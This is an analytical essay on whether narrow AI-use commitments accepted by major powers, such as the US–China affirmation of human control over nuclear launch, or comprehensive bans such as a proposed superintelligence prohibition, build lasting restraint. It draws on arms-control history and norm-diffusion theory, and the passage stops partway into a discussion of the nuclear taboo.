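# Narrow AI use norms that major powers accept and comprehensive bans they reject: which builds lasting restraint?

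## The two strategies and what would count as lasting restraint

People who want states to hold back from dangerous uses of artificial intelligence (AI) have followed two broad strategies. Some diplomats and researchers seek commitments on single uses of AI that the most powerful states are willing to make. Many campaigners instead seek a complete ban on a dangerous kind of AI, although the leading states refuse for now to join one. Both strategies have precedents in nuclear arms control, and much of the debate about AI is over which part of nuclear history it resembles.

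### Narrow norms and complete bans

A narrow use norm is a shared rule against one specific use of a technology, which leaves the technology itself legal. The clearest nuclear example is the expectation that no state will fire a nuclear weapon in war, though states that have such weapons may go on building and modernizing them. The usual AI example is from 16 November 2024, when US President Joe Biden met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." On military AI in general they only stressed prudence and responsibility, so both armed forces remain free to build what they like and use it for almost anything else.

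A comprehensive ban forbids developing, possessing and using a whole class of technology. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), adopted in 2017, is an example. According to allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026), the treaty's members may not develop, make, test, acquire, keep, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons.

The closest AI equivalent is so far only a demand. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, organized a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories, which gives some idea of the range. The Future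 of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* has 71,390 signatures. It is conditional: the prohibition would stay until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do the work safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. (The word "superintelligence" now needs some care. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) notes that the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" as its name for the technology in general.)

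Some proposals go well beyond a rule about one use but stop short of a prohibition. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reported on an essay that recommends a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, under which companies in several countries would keep scaling towards superintelligence, but slowly and in the open.

### Promises and treaties

How much a rule covers is separate from its legal force. A legally binding instrument, such as a treaty or protocol, creates legal duties for the states that join it, while a political commitment is a public promise that creates none. The difference depends on what the parties intend. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, a text counts as an international agreement only if the parties intend it to bind them legally, and not merely politically or personally. A narrow norm or a comprehensive ban can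 take either form. The partial test ban of 1963, which outlawed nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, was narrow and legally binding, while the Lima affirmation is narrow and political.

Governments like political commitments because they are quick to make. *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), a report by the US Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service, quotes a 2025 submission in which the United States praised their "flexibility" and minimal procedure. The report counts a multilateral text on the responsible military use of AI among them. For every such instrument whose legal basis the State Department had published by July 2026, the department relied solely on the president's own constitutional authority, so a later president can presumably drop one as easily as an earlier one made it. The statute that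 requires the government to report these commitments to Congress also does not appear to explicitly require that oral ones be written down.

A treaty is harder to make than a political commitment, and that difficulty is part of its value. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins 2005) argues that a government stakes more of its reputation by ratifying a treaty than by announcing a policy, because ratification ties its conduct to the general principle that states keep their treaties. The government must also assemble a domestic coalition that includes people who want to limit what it can do. Political commitments may still create moral and political incentives to comply, and they sometimes serve as first drafts of binding agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)*.

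### Two nuclear precedents

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The nuclear-armed states have joined no treaty that forbids such use in general, so this restraint did not depend on one. One explanation is the nuclear taboo, the widely shared sense that using these weapons is wrong. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads Longview Philanthropy's nuclear weapons programme, wrote in Asterisk that the taboo began to emerge as the details of Hiroshima and Nagasaki became public, and that leaders who saw what nuclear war would entail often recoiled. Supporters of narrow norms for AI find this history encouraging.

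The TPNW entered into force in 2021. By the end of November 2026 it had 75 states parties and 26 further signatories, which together are a majority of the world's countries, but none of them has nuclear weapons. Its first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a consensus declaration and nine decisions, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). More than 12,000 warheads remain. Critics see the treaty as a warning about bans that the important states will not join. Its supporters reply that non-use cannot last without abolition. According to allAfrica, the conference's president, Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, said it "defies credibility" that states could keep the weapons forever and never use them, by design or by accident.

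### Why the choice matters

Campaigns have little money and diplomats have few openings, so work on one strategy often takes effort away from the other. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign-policy think tank, made an early version of this argument against the ban side, warning leaders that a focus on superintelligence could divert resources from more certain AI problems and push important voices out of the debate. The think tank treated such systems as speculative. That premise looks weaker after three years of rapid progress, but the worry about scarce attention does not depend entirely on it. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* goes further, calling the solutions that "doomers" propose "unrealistic and ineffectual" and adding that they risk drowning out a more sober public discussion.

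The ban side makes a similar complaint. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, leans towards working on strong rules, because weak ones are unlikely to prevent human extinction on their own and there may not be much time. It also warns of possible "regulation fatigue", in which politicians pass a weak law and feel they have dealt with the matter. The essay concedes that weak rules could instead make strong ones easier to imagine, and it would take evidence to show which way the effect runs.

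*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the real uncertainty is whether world leaders will come to believe in the danger. If they do, it argues, stopping is realistic, and past weapons treaties offer some precedent for checking compliance. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, states the underlying premise that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, from Miotti's campaign group ControlAI, rejects a ban on new datacentres in the United States alone as unilateral disarmament. It asks instead for a global prohibition through conditional agreements, so that no country puts itself at a disadvantage by stopping alone. ControlAI's plan therefore requires the major powers to join, whereas the TPNW's supporters brought their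 treaty into force without the nuclear-armed states.

The two strategies can also be combined, sometimes with almost no extra effort. The Effective Altruism Forum essay cites SB 53 and the RAISE Act, bills in California and New York that place safety duties on developers of the most advanced models. Neither competed with a stronger bill, so groups that spent most of their time on strong measures could endorse them with a single statement, and many did. States can combine the strategies too. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, sees merit in a global treaty that would stigmatize especially dangerous AI, and suggests beginning with norms in narrower, military areas. In January 2024 McNamara thought even those norms were unlikely for the time being, but the Lima affirmation came ten months later. Combining the strategies has larger drawbacks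 when both need the same negotiators, or when a government can use a small promise as its reason for refusing a large one.

### Four tests

Lasting restraint means that states hold back from something they could gain by doing, and go on doing so through crises and changes of government. Four questions help to tell it apart from a good press release:

1. Who accepts the rule?
2. Does behaviour differ from what the state would have done anyway?
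3. Does the rule survive a crisis or a change of government?
4. Does it spread to more states, or deepen into stronger obligations?

International relations scholars disagree on how to measure a norm's strength, and their measures overlap. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) reviews work that measures it by the norm's legal character, by compliance, or by how far states agree on the norm, and finds that the choice of measure has often led to competing conclusions.

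To assess acceptance, Simmons and Jo (2019), in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, recommend looking at how broadly important actors support a norm in their beliefs, rhetoric and actions. A norm can have many supporters without having the most important ones. The TPNW has 75 parties, none of them a nuclear power, while the Lima affirmation has the support of only two governments, but they are the two leading AI powers. Russia, whose position matters for any weapons norm, did not take part in the affirmation. Simmons and Jo also count non-state actors, which matter more for AI than they did for warheads because private companies build the technology.

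Behaviour is the hardest of the four to judge, because it requires a comparison with what states would have done without the rule. Survival is easier to observe but takes time. The Lima affirmation has been through one change of government in the United States. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. China has had the same leader throughout, so the affirmation has not yet been tested by a change of leadership there. Making a rule legally binding does not guarantee its survival either. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

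Supporters of small steps hope that such steps will spread and deepen, and their best case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Robichaud's Asterisk essay describes the treaty in its early years as "more signal than barrier": France and China stayed out, verification was poor, and several states with active weapons programmes declined to join. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting states drew up a list of items that required international safeguards, and a suppliers' group wrote guidelines for sensitive sales. The international inspectorate sought wider access after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme in the 1990s. The treaty now has 191 parties. Robichaud concludes that weak first rules for AI are no cause for despair. But strengthening the nuclear rules took about three decades and some alarming shocks, and the rules restrained states without the bomb far more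 than states that had it.

### Why acceptance proves little

Almost all the evidence on both strategies has a selection problem, because states choose which rules to accept and tend to choose rules that place little burden on them. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, notes that cautious governments often negotiate "shallow" agreements that essentially enshrine the status quo, which is one way to keep violations rare. High compliance may then show only that the signatories promised to do what they would have done anyway.

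The classic statement is *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), which responds to scholars impressed by how well states keep treaties with hardly any enforcement. It compares these scholars to a board member who counts wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. She hears about equally few mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals don't matter, without considering that the under-rehearsed orchestras have switched to easier pieces.

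One way to judge a treaty is by its depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. By that standard, some famous agreements look shallow. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels when the United States had none under construction. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

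Downs and colleagues also use a model to explain why deep commitments are hard to sustain. Two states each charge a 100 percent tariff, and both could gain by cutting it. Each would gain still more, for one round, by cheating while the other complied. The only deterrent is that the other side would then raise its tariff again for some number of rounds. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if the punishment lasts two rounds. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and with the paper's numbers no cut beyond about 37 percent holds even if the punishment never ends. If arms rules work like this, success with easy commitments is weak evidence that hard ones would hold without enforcement. Advocates of a superintelligence ban mostly accept this point, which is why they insist on monitoring and penalties.

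The treaties that ended the Cold War are a problem for the argument that deep cuts need enforcement. They had no enforcement clauses, yet START reduced warheads by 40 percent. The paper replies that one of the signatories was collapsing, which is plausible but makes the theory somewhat hard to disprove. The timing of cuts is also disputed. Downs and colleagues count it against the Montreal Protocol, the agreement on ozone-depleting chemicals, that most of the cuts came before ratification. Simmons and Hopkins argue that early compliance can be an effect of the treaty, since a government about to stake its reputation has reason to prepare.

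Von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) and the reply by Simmons and Hopkins are a rare attempt to quantify the problem, using an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for current transactions. Simmons had earlier estimated that accepting the rule made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein corrected for selection and got 13. Simmons and Hopkins reran von Stein's model without the correction and found that the correction accounted for only three or four points of the gap, while other modelling choices explained most of the rest. Their own method gave an effect close to Simmons's original estimate. So treaties can both screen for states likely to comply and constrain their behaviour, at least for payments rules, where researchers can compare many countries over many years. Military AI involves only two or three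 major powers and a record of a few years, which is too little data for a regression to separate the two effects.

Under both strategies, the states that accept a rule tend to be the ones it constrains least. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch requires little of a government that never meant to give up that control. Joining the TPNW likewise requires little of a state that has already renounced the bomb under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as nearly all TPNW members have. Refusal is, if anything, more informative than acceptance, since it suggests that the rule would have required the refuser to give something up.

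How hard a commitment is to keep can also change with time. Simmons and Hopkins point out that governments commit themselves without foreseeing every condition that will tempt them to renege, and that the reputation they have staked starts to matter when the temptation arrives. A commitment about AI that was easy to keep in 2024 could become hard to keep once a rival's machines decide faster than any officer can, and its effect on behaviour would be visible only then.

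## Theories of how small commitments and complete bans change what states do

The first signatures on an agreement prove little, so more depends on whether other states later join and whether the promise begins to constrain the governments that made it. Scholars of norms, crowds and diplomacy have theories about both, nearly all of which predate the current debate about AI.

### How a norm spreads

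*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink 1998) gives the best-known account of how norms spread among states. It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and it separates whether a norm exists from whether states obey it. A government's excuses can be evidence of a norm. When the United States explained why it still needed landmines in South Korea, it acknowledged an emerging rule against them, because without such a rule it would not have needed to explain.

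In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, a successful norm goes through three stages. It emerges when campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to adopt it. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who, after witnessing the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and bring about the first Geneva Convention. If the campaigners win over enough governments, a norm cascade follows. Other states adopt the norm quickly, often with no pressure at home, because they want legitimacy, a sense of belonging, or the good opinion of their peers. In the last stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted and hardly anyone debates it, as is now the case with the rule that armies should spare medics.

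Women's suffrage is their main example of the change in pace. Twenty states adopted it between the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Every country that gave women the vote before 1930 did so under strong pressure from its own suffrage organizations, but some later did so without any such pressure.

Finnemore and Sikkink conclude from cases like this that a cascade rarely begins before about a third of the world's states have adopted a norm. Sixty states, roughly a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines in May 1997, and by December 124 had joined the Ottawa treaty. Which states adopt the norm also matters. A state is critical if the norm's purpose would suffer without it, so a country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to banning them. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South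 Africa was under Nelson Mandela.

More than a third of states have joined the TPNW, but none of them has nuclear weapons. Only two states have made the Lima affirmation, though both are critical states.

### Starting without the critical states

Norm cascades have begun without the strongest states. New Zealand, Australia and Finland gave women the vote first, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later. But suffrage is an easy case, because a Finnish woman could vote whether or not an American woman could. A state that gives up a weapon while its rival keeps it may be worse off than before.

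The landmine ban is a closer parallel. The United States refused to join, and the norm cascaded anyway. But France and Britain, which both produced landmines, decided to support the treaty in mid-1997, just after a third of states had come to support it and a few months before the rush to join. Because the two events were so close together, it is hard to tell whether the number of supporters or the decision by the two producers set off the rush. A great power's opposition may even help a ban gain members, because it leaves room for middle-sized states that want to lead, and campaigners can recruit them with praise instead of shame. Whether the ban also changes the conduct of states that stay outside depends on stigmatization, which the number of signatures doesn't measure.

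Finnemore and Sikkink admit that scholars have no theory of why norms tip and no way to predict when one will. Their figure of one third comes from norms that succeeded, and many norms fail. The temperance movement shared many of its organizers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage, but it never reached a tipping point. *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) found in an experiment that a minority that reached a critical size could consistently overturn a group's established convention. But the participants only had to coordinate with one another, so they lost little by switching once others had, which is rarely true of states that disarm.

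Peer pressure is also likely to have the least effect on the leading military powers, whose support campaigners need most. Finnemore and Sikkink expect governments that feel insecure about their international standing to embrace new norms most eagerly, and these powers have less reason than most to feel that way. Clear and specific norms do better than vague ones, and so do norms that protect innocent people from bodily harm, especially when the chain from cause to effect is short. A norm against weapons that choose their own targets fits this description fairly well, but campaigners against superintelligence have to warn of a harm that has not happened yet, through a chain of events that many people find hard to picture.

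### Ten states and one missing link

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave a mechanism for tipping points. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will, the point where the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs. His main example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover any yes-or-no decision whose costs depend on how many others make the same choice, such as whether to strike or how to vote.

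Suppose ten states are deciding whether to adopt a rule against some use of AI. Each has a threshold, which is the number of other states that must adopt the rule before it will. One state has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 9. The state with threshold 0 adopts first, and each adoption triggers the next until all ten have adopted.

If the second state's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first state still adopts, but no other state will adopt after only one has, so adoption stops at one. The other nine thresholds are unchanged, and the average rises only from 4.5 to 4.6.

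In general, if *F*(*x*) is the share of the group with thresholds no higher than *x*, and *r*(*t*) is the share that has joined by round *t*, then

$$r(t+1) = F(r(t))$$

and the process stops where *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter warned against reading people's dispositions off the collective result. In his own version, with 100 people in a square, newspapers would report one crowd as radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds differ by a single person. In the same way, a treaty that fails to spread may have many governments waiting to join it, and a treaty that spreads fast may have few believers.

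This is perhaps the best theoretical argument for starting with a small commitment. A weaker rule would require the hesitant second state to give up less, so that state's threshold may fall from 2 back to 1, and then all ten adopt. Two powerful states adopting together could have the same effect, since governments waiting for two adopters would get both at once.

States that accept a weak rule may still reject a demanding one. Suppose all ten states sign a version that demands almost nothing. The demanding version still has its own thresholds, with the same gap at 1, and signing the weak rule helps only if it lowers them. Something like this seems to have happened with a plan to clean up the Mediterranean. Finnemore and Sikkink cite the clean-up as a success for ecologists, who persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded people. Downs and colleagues cite the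 Mediterranean Plan as "an embarrassing failure" because it reached consensus by dropping every meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution kept rising. Both may be right, since ecologists could win the agencies without winning the limits.

Granovetter's simple model also doesn't let states leave, which is a serious gap in explaining lasting restraint. Suppose all ten states have adopted, and each stays only while as many others remain as it needed in order to join. If the last joiner leaves, the other nine stay, but if the founder leaves, the last joiner has only eight partners and leaves too. Each departure then leaves another state one partner short, until none remain. More generally, when a state that needed *k* others leaves, only *k* members remain.

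By this reasoning, an early adopter does the most damage to a norm by leaving, and the early adopters of human control over nuclear launch are the United States and China. Internalization would offer some protection, because once officers have absorbed a rule in training, a government may keep it with fewer partners than it first demanded.

Some groups never start cooperating because each member waits for the others to go first. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states would disarm only after the other eight had, none would disarm, even if all nine preferred a world without the weapons. One remedy is an agreement that takes effect only when everyone has joined. ControlAI's proposal for conditional agreements on superintelligence follows this logic.

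### Why a cheap promise might hold

None of this explains why a government would keep a promise that required no sacrifice and that nobody can enforce. The answer depends largely on what the governments want. In a coordination problem, each side is happy to do its part as long as the other does, much as drivers keep to one side of the road with little policing. A statement can then help by creating a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option that people converge on because it stands out. "A human decides" is a good focal point because it is simple and a breach would be fairly clear in principle. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, as with the tariffs that Downs and colleagues modelled, and a focal point does not remove that temptation.

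Keeping humans in charge of nuclear launch looks more like a coordination problem than most arms control does. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) argues that leaders avoid tying their own hands because they dread being dragged into the wrong war. Schelling and others thought that states did tie their hands to make threats believable, for instance by signing alliances, stationing small forces abroad as tripwires or even letting a computer start a war. If Reiter is right, leaders who promised to keep the launch decision away from machines would be preserving a freedom they already value. The promise would be shallow because it would require little change, and it might last for the same reason. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system is a possible counterexample, since proponents of the view Reiter disputes treat it as a real delegation of the launch decision to a computer.

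Reputation may also strengthen commitments. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* uses a model to show how a threat can carry information even when it is only words. Governments know that a threat can dangerously change how others see their intentions, so they tend to make one only when they are resolved enough to accept the danger. A promise of restraint might work in a similar way, since a government that breaks it gives its rivals a reason to distrust its next promise. The parallel is loose, because a threat can bring trouble at once, whereas a promise of restraint pleases nearly everyone until somebody breaks it.

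Bureaucracies can also help promises last. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how professional training gives soldiers, lawyers and economists lasting views about what is proper, and how repeated joint work on technical tasks can build habits of trust. Once a line about human control enters a military manual, staff officers have to interpret it and procurement officials can check new systems against it. Later leaders then inherit these staff and procedures along with the text. Domestic critics can also quote the promise to a new government, and much advocacy consists of pointing out gaps between what governments say and what they do. But all of these effects depend on a written promise, which is a reason to worry about oral commitments.

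### Why it might not

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can sink costs by doing something expensive beforehand, such as mobilizing troops, or tie their hands by creating domestic audiences that will punish them if they fail to follow through. Governments may have a reason to bluff, but *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that a resolved actor can distinguish itself by sending a signal that an unresolved one would probably find too costly.

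A one-sentence affirmation about nuclear launch requires no spending, and because launch procedures are secret, voters would seldom learn of a breach and could hardly punish one. By Fearon's logic, a government that secretly meant to automate its launch decision could have signed as readily as one that did not. The affirmation may still be sincere, but the signature does not show that it is.

As a warning about more ambitious promises, Downs and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which they call the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. The treaty allowed countries to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions came out closer to 36,000. Japan's battleship *Yamato* was 95 percent heavier than announced. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations,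 and domestic politics hindered its response to those it knew about.

Their account of oil pollution at sea is more encouraging. From 1954 to 1978 an international rule limited how much oil tankers could discharge, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. Regulators then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which an inspector could see. A port could detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect.

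The tank rule applied to equipment that inspectors could check, and it carried a heavy penalty. Narrowness does not explain why its results differed from those of the discharge limits, because both rules were narrow. A promise that a human will make a decision resembles the discharge limits more than the tank rule. A government that wanted a stronger norm might attach it to some physical feature of the launch system, but it would then have to let a rival inspect that feature.

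### Breadth against depth

Even if states keep their promises, a comprehensive ban and a narrow norm can achieve different amounts. Suppose the world does 100 units of some harmful activity. If states that do 5 of those units join a comprehensive ban and stop entirely, the ban removes 5 units. If states that do 90 units accept a narrow norm that ends a tenth of what they do, the norm removes 9. The narrow norm removes more because it covers the states responsible for most of the harm.

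The result can change if the ban also stigmatizes the activity. The outsiders do 95 units, so if shame or pressure makes them cut back by 5 percent, that removes another 4.75 units, and the ban removes 9.75 in total, compared with 9 for the narrow norm. The two strategies break even when outsiders cut back by about 4.2 percent.

| Rule | Removed by members | Removed by stigma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
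| Narrow norm: states doing 90 units cut a tenth | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ban: states doing 5 units stop, outsiders carry on | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Same ban, and outsiders cut back by 5% | 5 | 4.75 | 9.75 |
| Ban whose members never did any, and outsiders cut back by 5% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The last row is closest to the TPNW, whose members have no nuclear weapons to give up. A ban like that has to reduce outsiders' activity by 9 percent to match the norm. If the norm's members would have dropped that tenth anyway, the norm removes nothing, and a ban with any stigma at all does better. But if the norm later deepened from a tenth to a fifth, it would remove 18 units, and the ban in the third row would need to cut outsiders' activity by nearly 14 percent to match it. The choice therefore depends on how much stigma affects states that reject a treaty and how often small rules deepen, both of which are very hard to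 measure.

The example assumes that demanding rules attract few members. Downs and colleagues suggest that this may be why many deep agreements are small, and that a group might do well to admit only states that will rarely need to cheat. But they say they do not know whether states must choose between tackling a problem aggressively and building a wide community.

The evidence since then is mixed. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, examined more than 200 global environmental treaties. Treaties with specific obligations had fewer ratifications, but monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference, and offers of assistance raised participation substantially. This suggests that diplomats may not always need to drop inspections to get many states to join.

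That result may not apply to weapons. The sample contains only treaties that governments concluded, and Bernauer and colleagues accept that some of the hardest problems may never lead to a treaty. Counting ratifications also gives every state equal weight, but arms control can fail because a single state stays out. And inspections of wetlands or waste seldom reveal military secrets, while arms inspections can.

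The trade-off may also depend on treating all members alike. Bernauer and colleagues cite a model by Gilligan in which it appears only when every member has to set its policy at the same level, and *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on world trade rules, reports that the few tests comparing agreements find little support for the trade-off. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already sets different obligations for states with and without nuclear weapons. An AI treaty could likewise require the most from the United States and China and very little from countries that train no large models. That would make it easier for most countries to join, but it would do nothing to reassure the United States and China, which would have to give up the most.

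### When one violator is enough

Calculations of this kind assume that every unit of activity contributes its share of the harm. The economist Scott Barrett classifies problems by how countries' efforts combine. In *Critical Factors for Providing Transnational Public Goods* (2006), he describes slowing climate change as a "summation" problem, because only the total reduction in emissions matters, regardless of where it occurs. Eradicating a disease is a "weakest link" problem, because failure in one country foils the whole effort. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and eradication depended on isolating that patient (Resources, *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*).

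Some AI harms add up, while others can result from a single failure. A rule that covers only some autonomous weapons or some armies still prevents some civilian deaths, but one machine's error could be enough to start a nuclear war. Campaigners against superintelligence believe it poses a similar danger, since one developer losing control of such a system would be enough to cause disaster. If they are right, stopping 95 percent of its development could leave the world almost as exposed as before.

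How exposed everyone remains depends on how likely the remaining violators are to cause the disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each run an independent 10 percent risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If one developer stops completely, the chance falls to about 61 percent. It also falls to about 61 percent if all ten accept a norm that cuts each one's risk by a tenth, to 9 percent. Even if nine stop, a 10 percent risk remains, and the tenth might speed up because it has no competitors or slow down because nobody is chasing it. If each developer were nearly certain to cause the disaster, nine of them stopping would barely reduce the risk.

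Barrett concludes that treaties suit summation problems, where partial membership still helps, but may be the wrong tool for weakest-link problems, which require every state to take part, because states are free to stay out. Enforcement also gets harder as the number of states grows. A punishment deters only if it is severe and the states that impose it are better off doing so than not. Canada and the United States can each credibly threaten to resume polluting the Great Lakes if the other does. In a large group, such a threat mostly hurts the states that carry it out, which is why other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases after the United States declined to take part.

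Only a few states could build superintelligence soon, and a ban agreed between two states is easier to police than one among 190. States usually enforce such a bargain by threatening to resume the forbidden activity, but a government that believed superintelligence would kill everyone would be unlikely to carry out that threat. It would have to threaten something else, such as sanctions. It would also have little wish to cheat, so enforcement matters most when governments disagree about the danger, or when one thinks it alone can manage the risk. A campaign for a ban therefore has to change what leaders believe as well as get them to sign.

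### Asking for everything first

A campaign can demand a complete ban without expecting to get one soon. Its supporters may hope to shift the Overton window, the range of positions that respectable people will consider, so that a strong partial rule begins to look moderate. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that activists who challenge a settled idea of what is appropriate may need to be openly inappropriate, as suffragettes were when they chained themselves to fences, broke windows and refused to pay taxes. Asking governments to give up a highly profitable technology is milder, but it has a somewhat similar function.

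Demanding a ban can also be a bargaining tactic. In Schelling's analysis, as Reiter describes it, a buyer gains by convincing the seller that a low offer is the most she will pay. Campaigners who would settle for less than a ban have the same reason to hide it. The tactic stops working if governments suspect a bluff. If the campaigners really will not settle, they cannot trade their demand for anything, and someone more flexible has to secure any concessions. Whether a radical demand helps or discredits these more flexible advocates is an empirical question, which researchers have studied in other movements as the radical flank effect.

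The reason to propose a comprehensive ban first is timing. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, a norm that has spread can become the standard of appropriateness that later norms have to compete with. If "responsible use" becomes the normal way to talk about military AI, anyone who proposes a ban has to explain why responsible use is not enough. Proposing the ban first avoids this problem, at least until the major powers agree on a narrower norm.

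The most principled objection to narrow norms is that a rule against one use may legitimize everything it leaves out. An agreement that humans must decide on nuclear use could imply that AI is unobjectionable elsewhere in nuclear command and control, for instance in reading sensor data or advising the commander. It could also imply that a nuclear war is acceptable if a human orders it. The history of chemical weapons gives this objection some support. Finnemore and Sikkink report the political scientist Richard Price's view that these weapons are no more terrible than others, yet only they have been prohibited in this way. An army that kills with high explosives does not attract the same condemnation as one that uses gas.

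Defenders of narrow rules can reply that silence is not approval, just as a law against drunk driving does not endorse speeding. Price's work also offers some support for the case for narrow rules. The ban on chemical weapons drew strength from their association with poison, which was already prohibited, so an older narrow rule helped sustain a newer one. But the link between an old norm and a new one is seldom obvious, and activists have to build it.

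The objection that a narrow norm legitimizes what it omits is at least partly testable. If it is right, officials should begin to cite the norm in defence of uses it does not cover, such as automated warning or targeting. If the norm works as a precedent, diplomats should cite it when they ask for the next restriction. Both could happen, even at the same conference, and much would then depend on who had more influence over how people read the original text.

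## Historical studies of the nuclear taboo, which grew without a treaty

Deterrence explains much of why no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, because a government that fires first at another nuclear power can expect retaliation. It explains less about wars against opponents that had no bomb. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan without using any. States without the bomb have also attacked states that had it, as Argentina did when it fought Britain over the Falklands in 1982. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald starts from these puzzles and argues that a shared belief that nuclear use is wrong is essential to explaining the pattern, though she does not claim that this belief explains most of it.

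### Looking for a taboo in the archives

Tannenwald uses "taboo" to mean the belief that nuclear weapons should not be used, rather than non-use itself. Non-use alone therefore doesn't prove that a taboo exists, so she looks for evidence of the belief in what officials said to one another. Her sources are declassified records of US decisions, participants' memoirs, other historians' work and some interviews with policymakers.

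If only material interests mattered, those records should show officials weighing the risk of escalation, the supply of bombs and their military value. If a taboo mattered, the records should also contain what Tannenwald calls "taboo talk". Some officials might complain that a prohibition stood in their way and count it as a disadvantage of using the bomb. Others might refuse to consider the weapon because using it would simply be wrong, which suggests that they had absorbed the norm. Tannenwald also asks which side had to justify itself in each debate, those who wanted to use the bomb or those who didn't.

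What officials say can mislead, and they like to sound principled in their memoirs. Her best answer is that some of the strongest testimony comes from officials who hated the taboo and had no motive to invent it.

She examined four wars: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. In all of them the United States could have used nuclear weapons without fearing that its opponent would reply in kind. That makes the comparison cleaner, but it means the cases say little about crises between the superpowers, such as the one over Cuba in 1962. Tannenwald's 2007 book, which has the same title as the article, covers the same four wars. (A review of it, Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Nuclear Taboo*, traces her interest in the subject to her experiences with the anti-nuclear movement. That is worth knowing, though anyone can check the documents.)

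### Four wars

There was no nuclear taboo in 1945. The few officials with doubts had to argue against a general assumption that the United States would use the bomb as soon as it was ready. Conventional bombing had already destroyed whole cities. According to *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005), the firebombing of Tokyo that March killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, and the Hiroshima bomb immediately killed 70,000 to 80,000. About 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombings.

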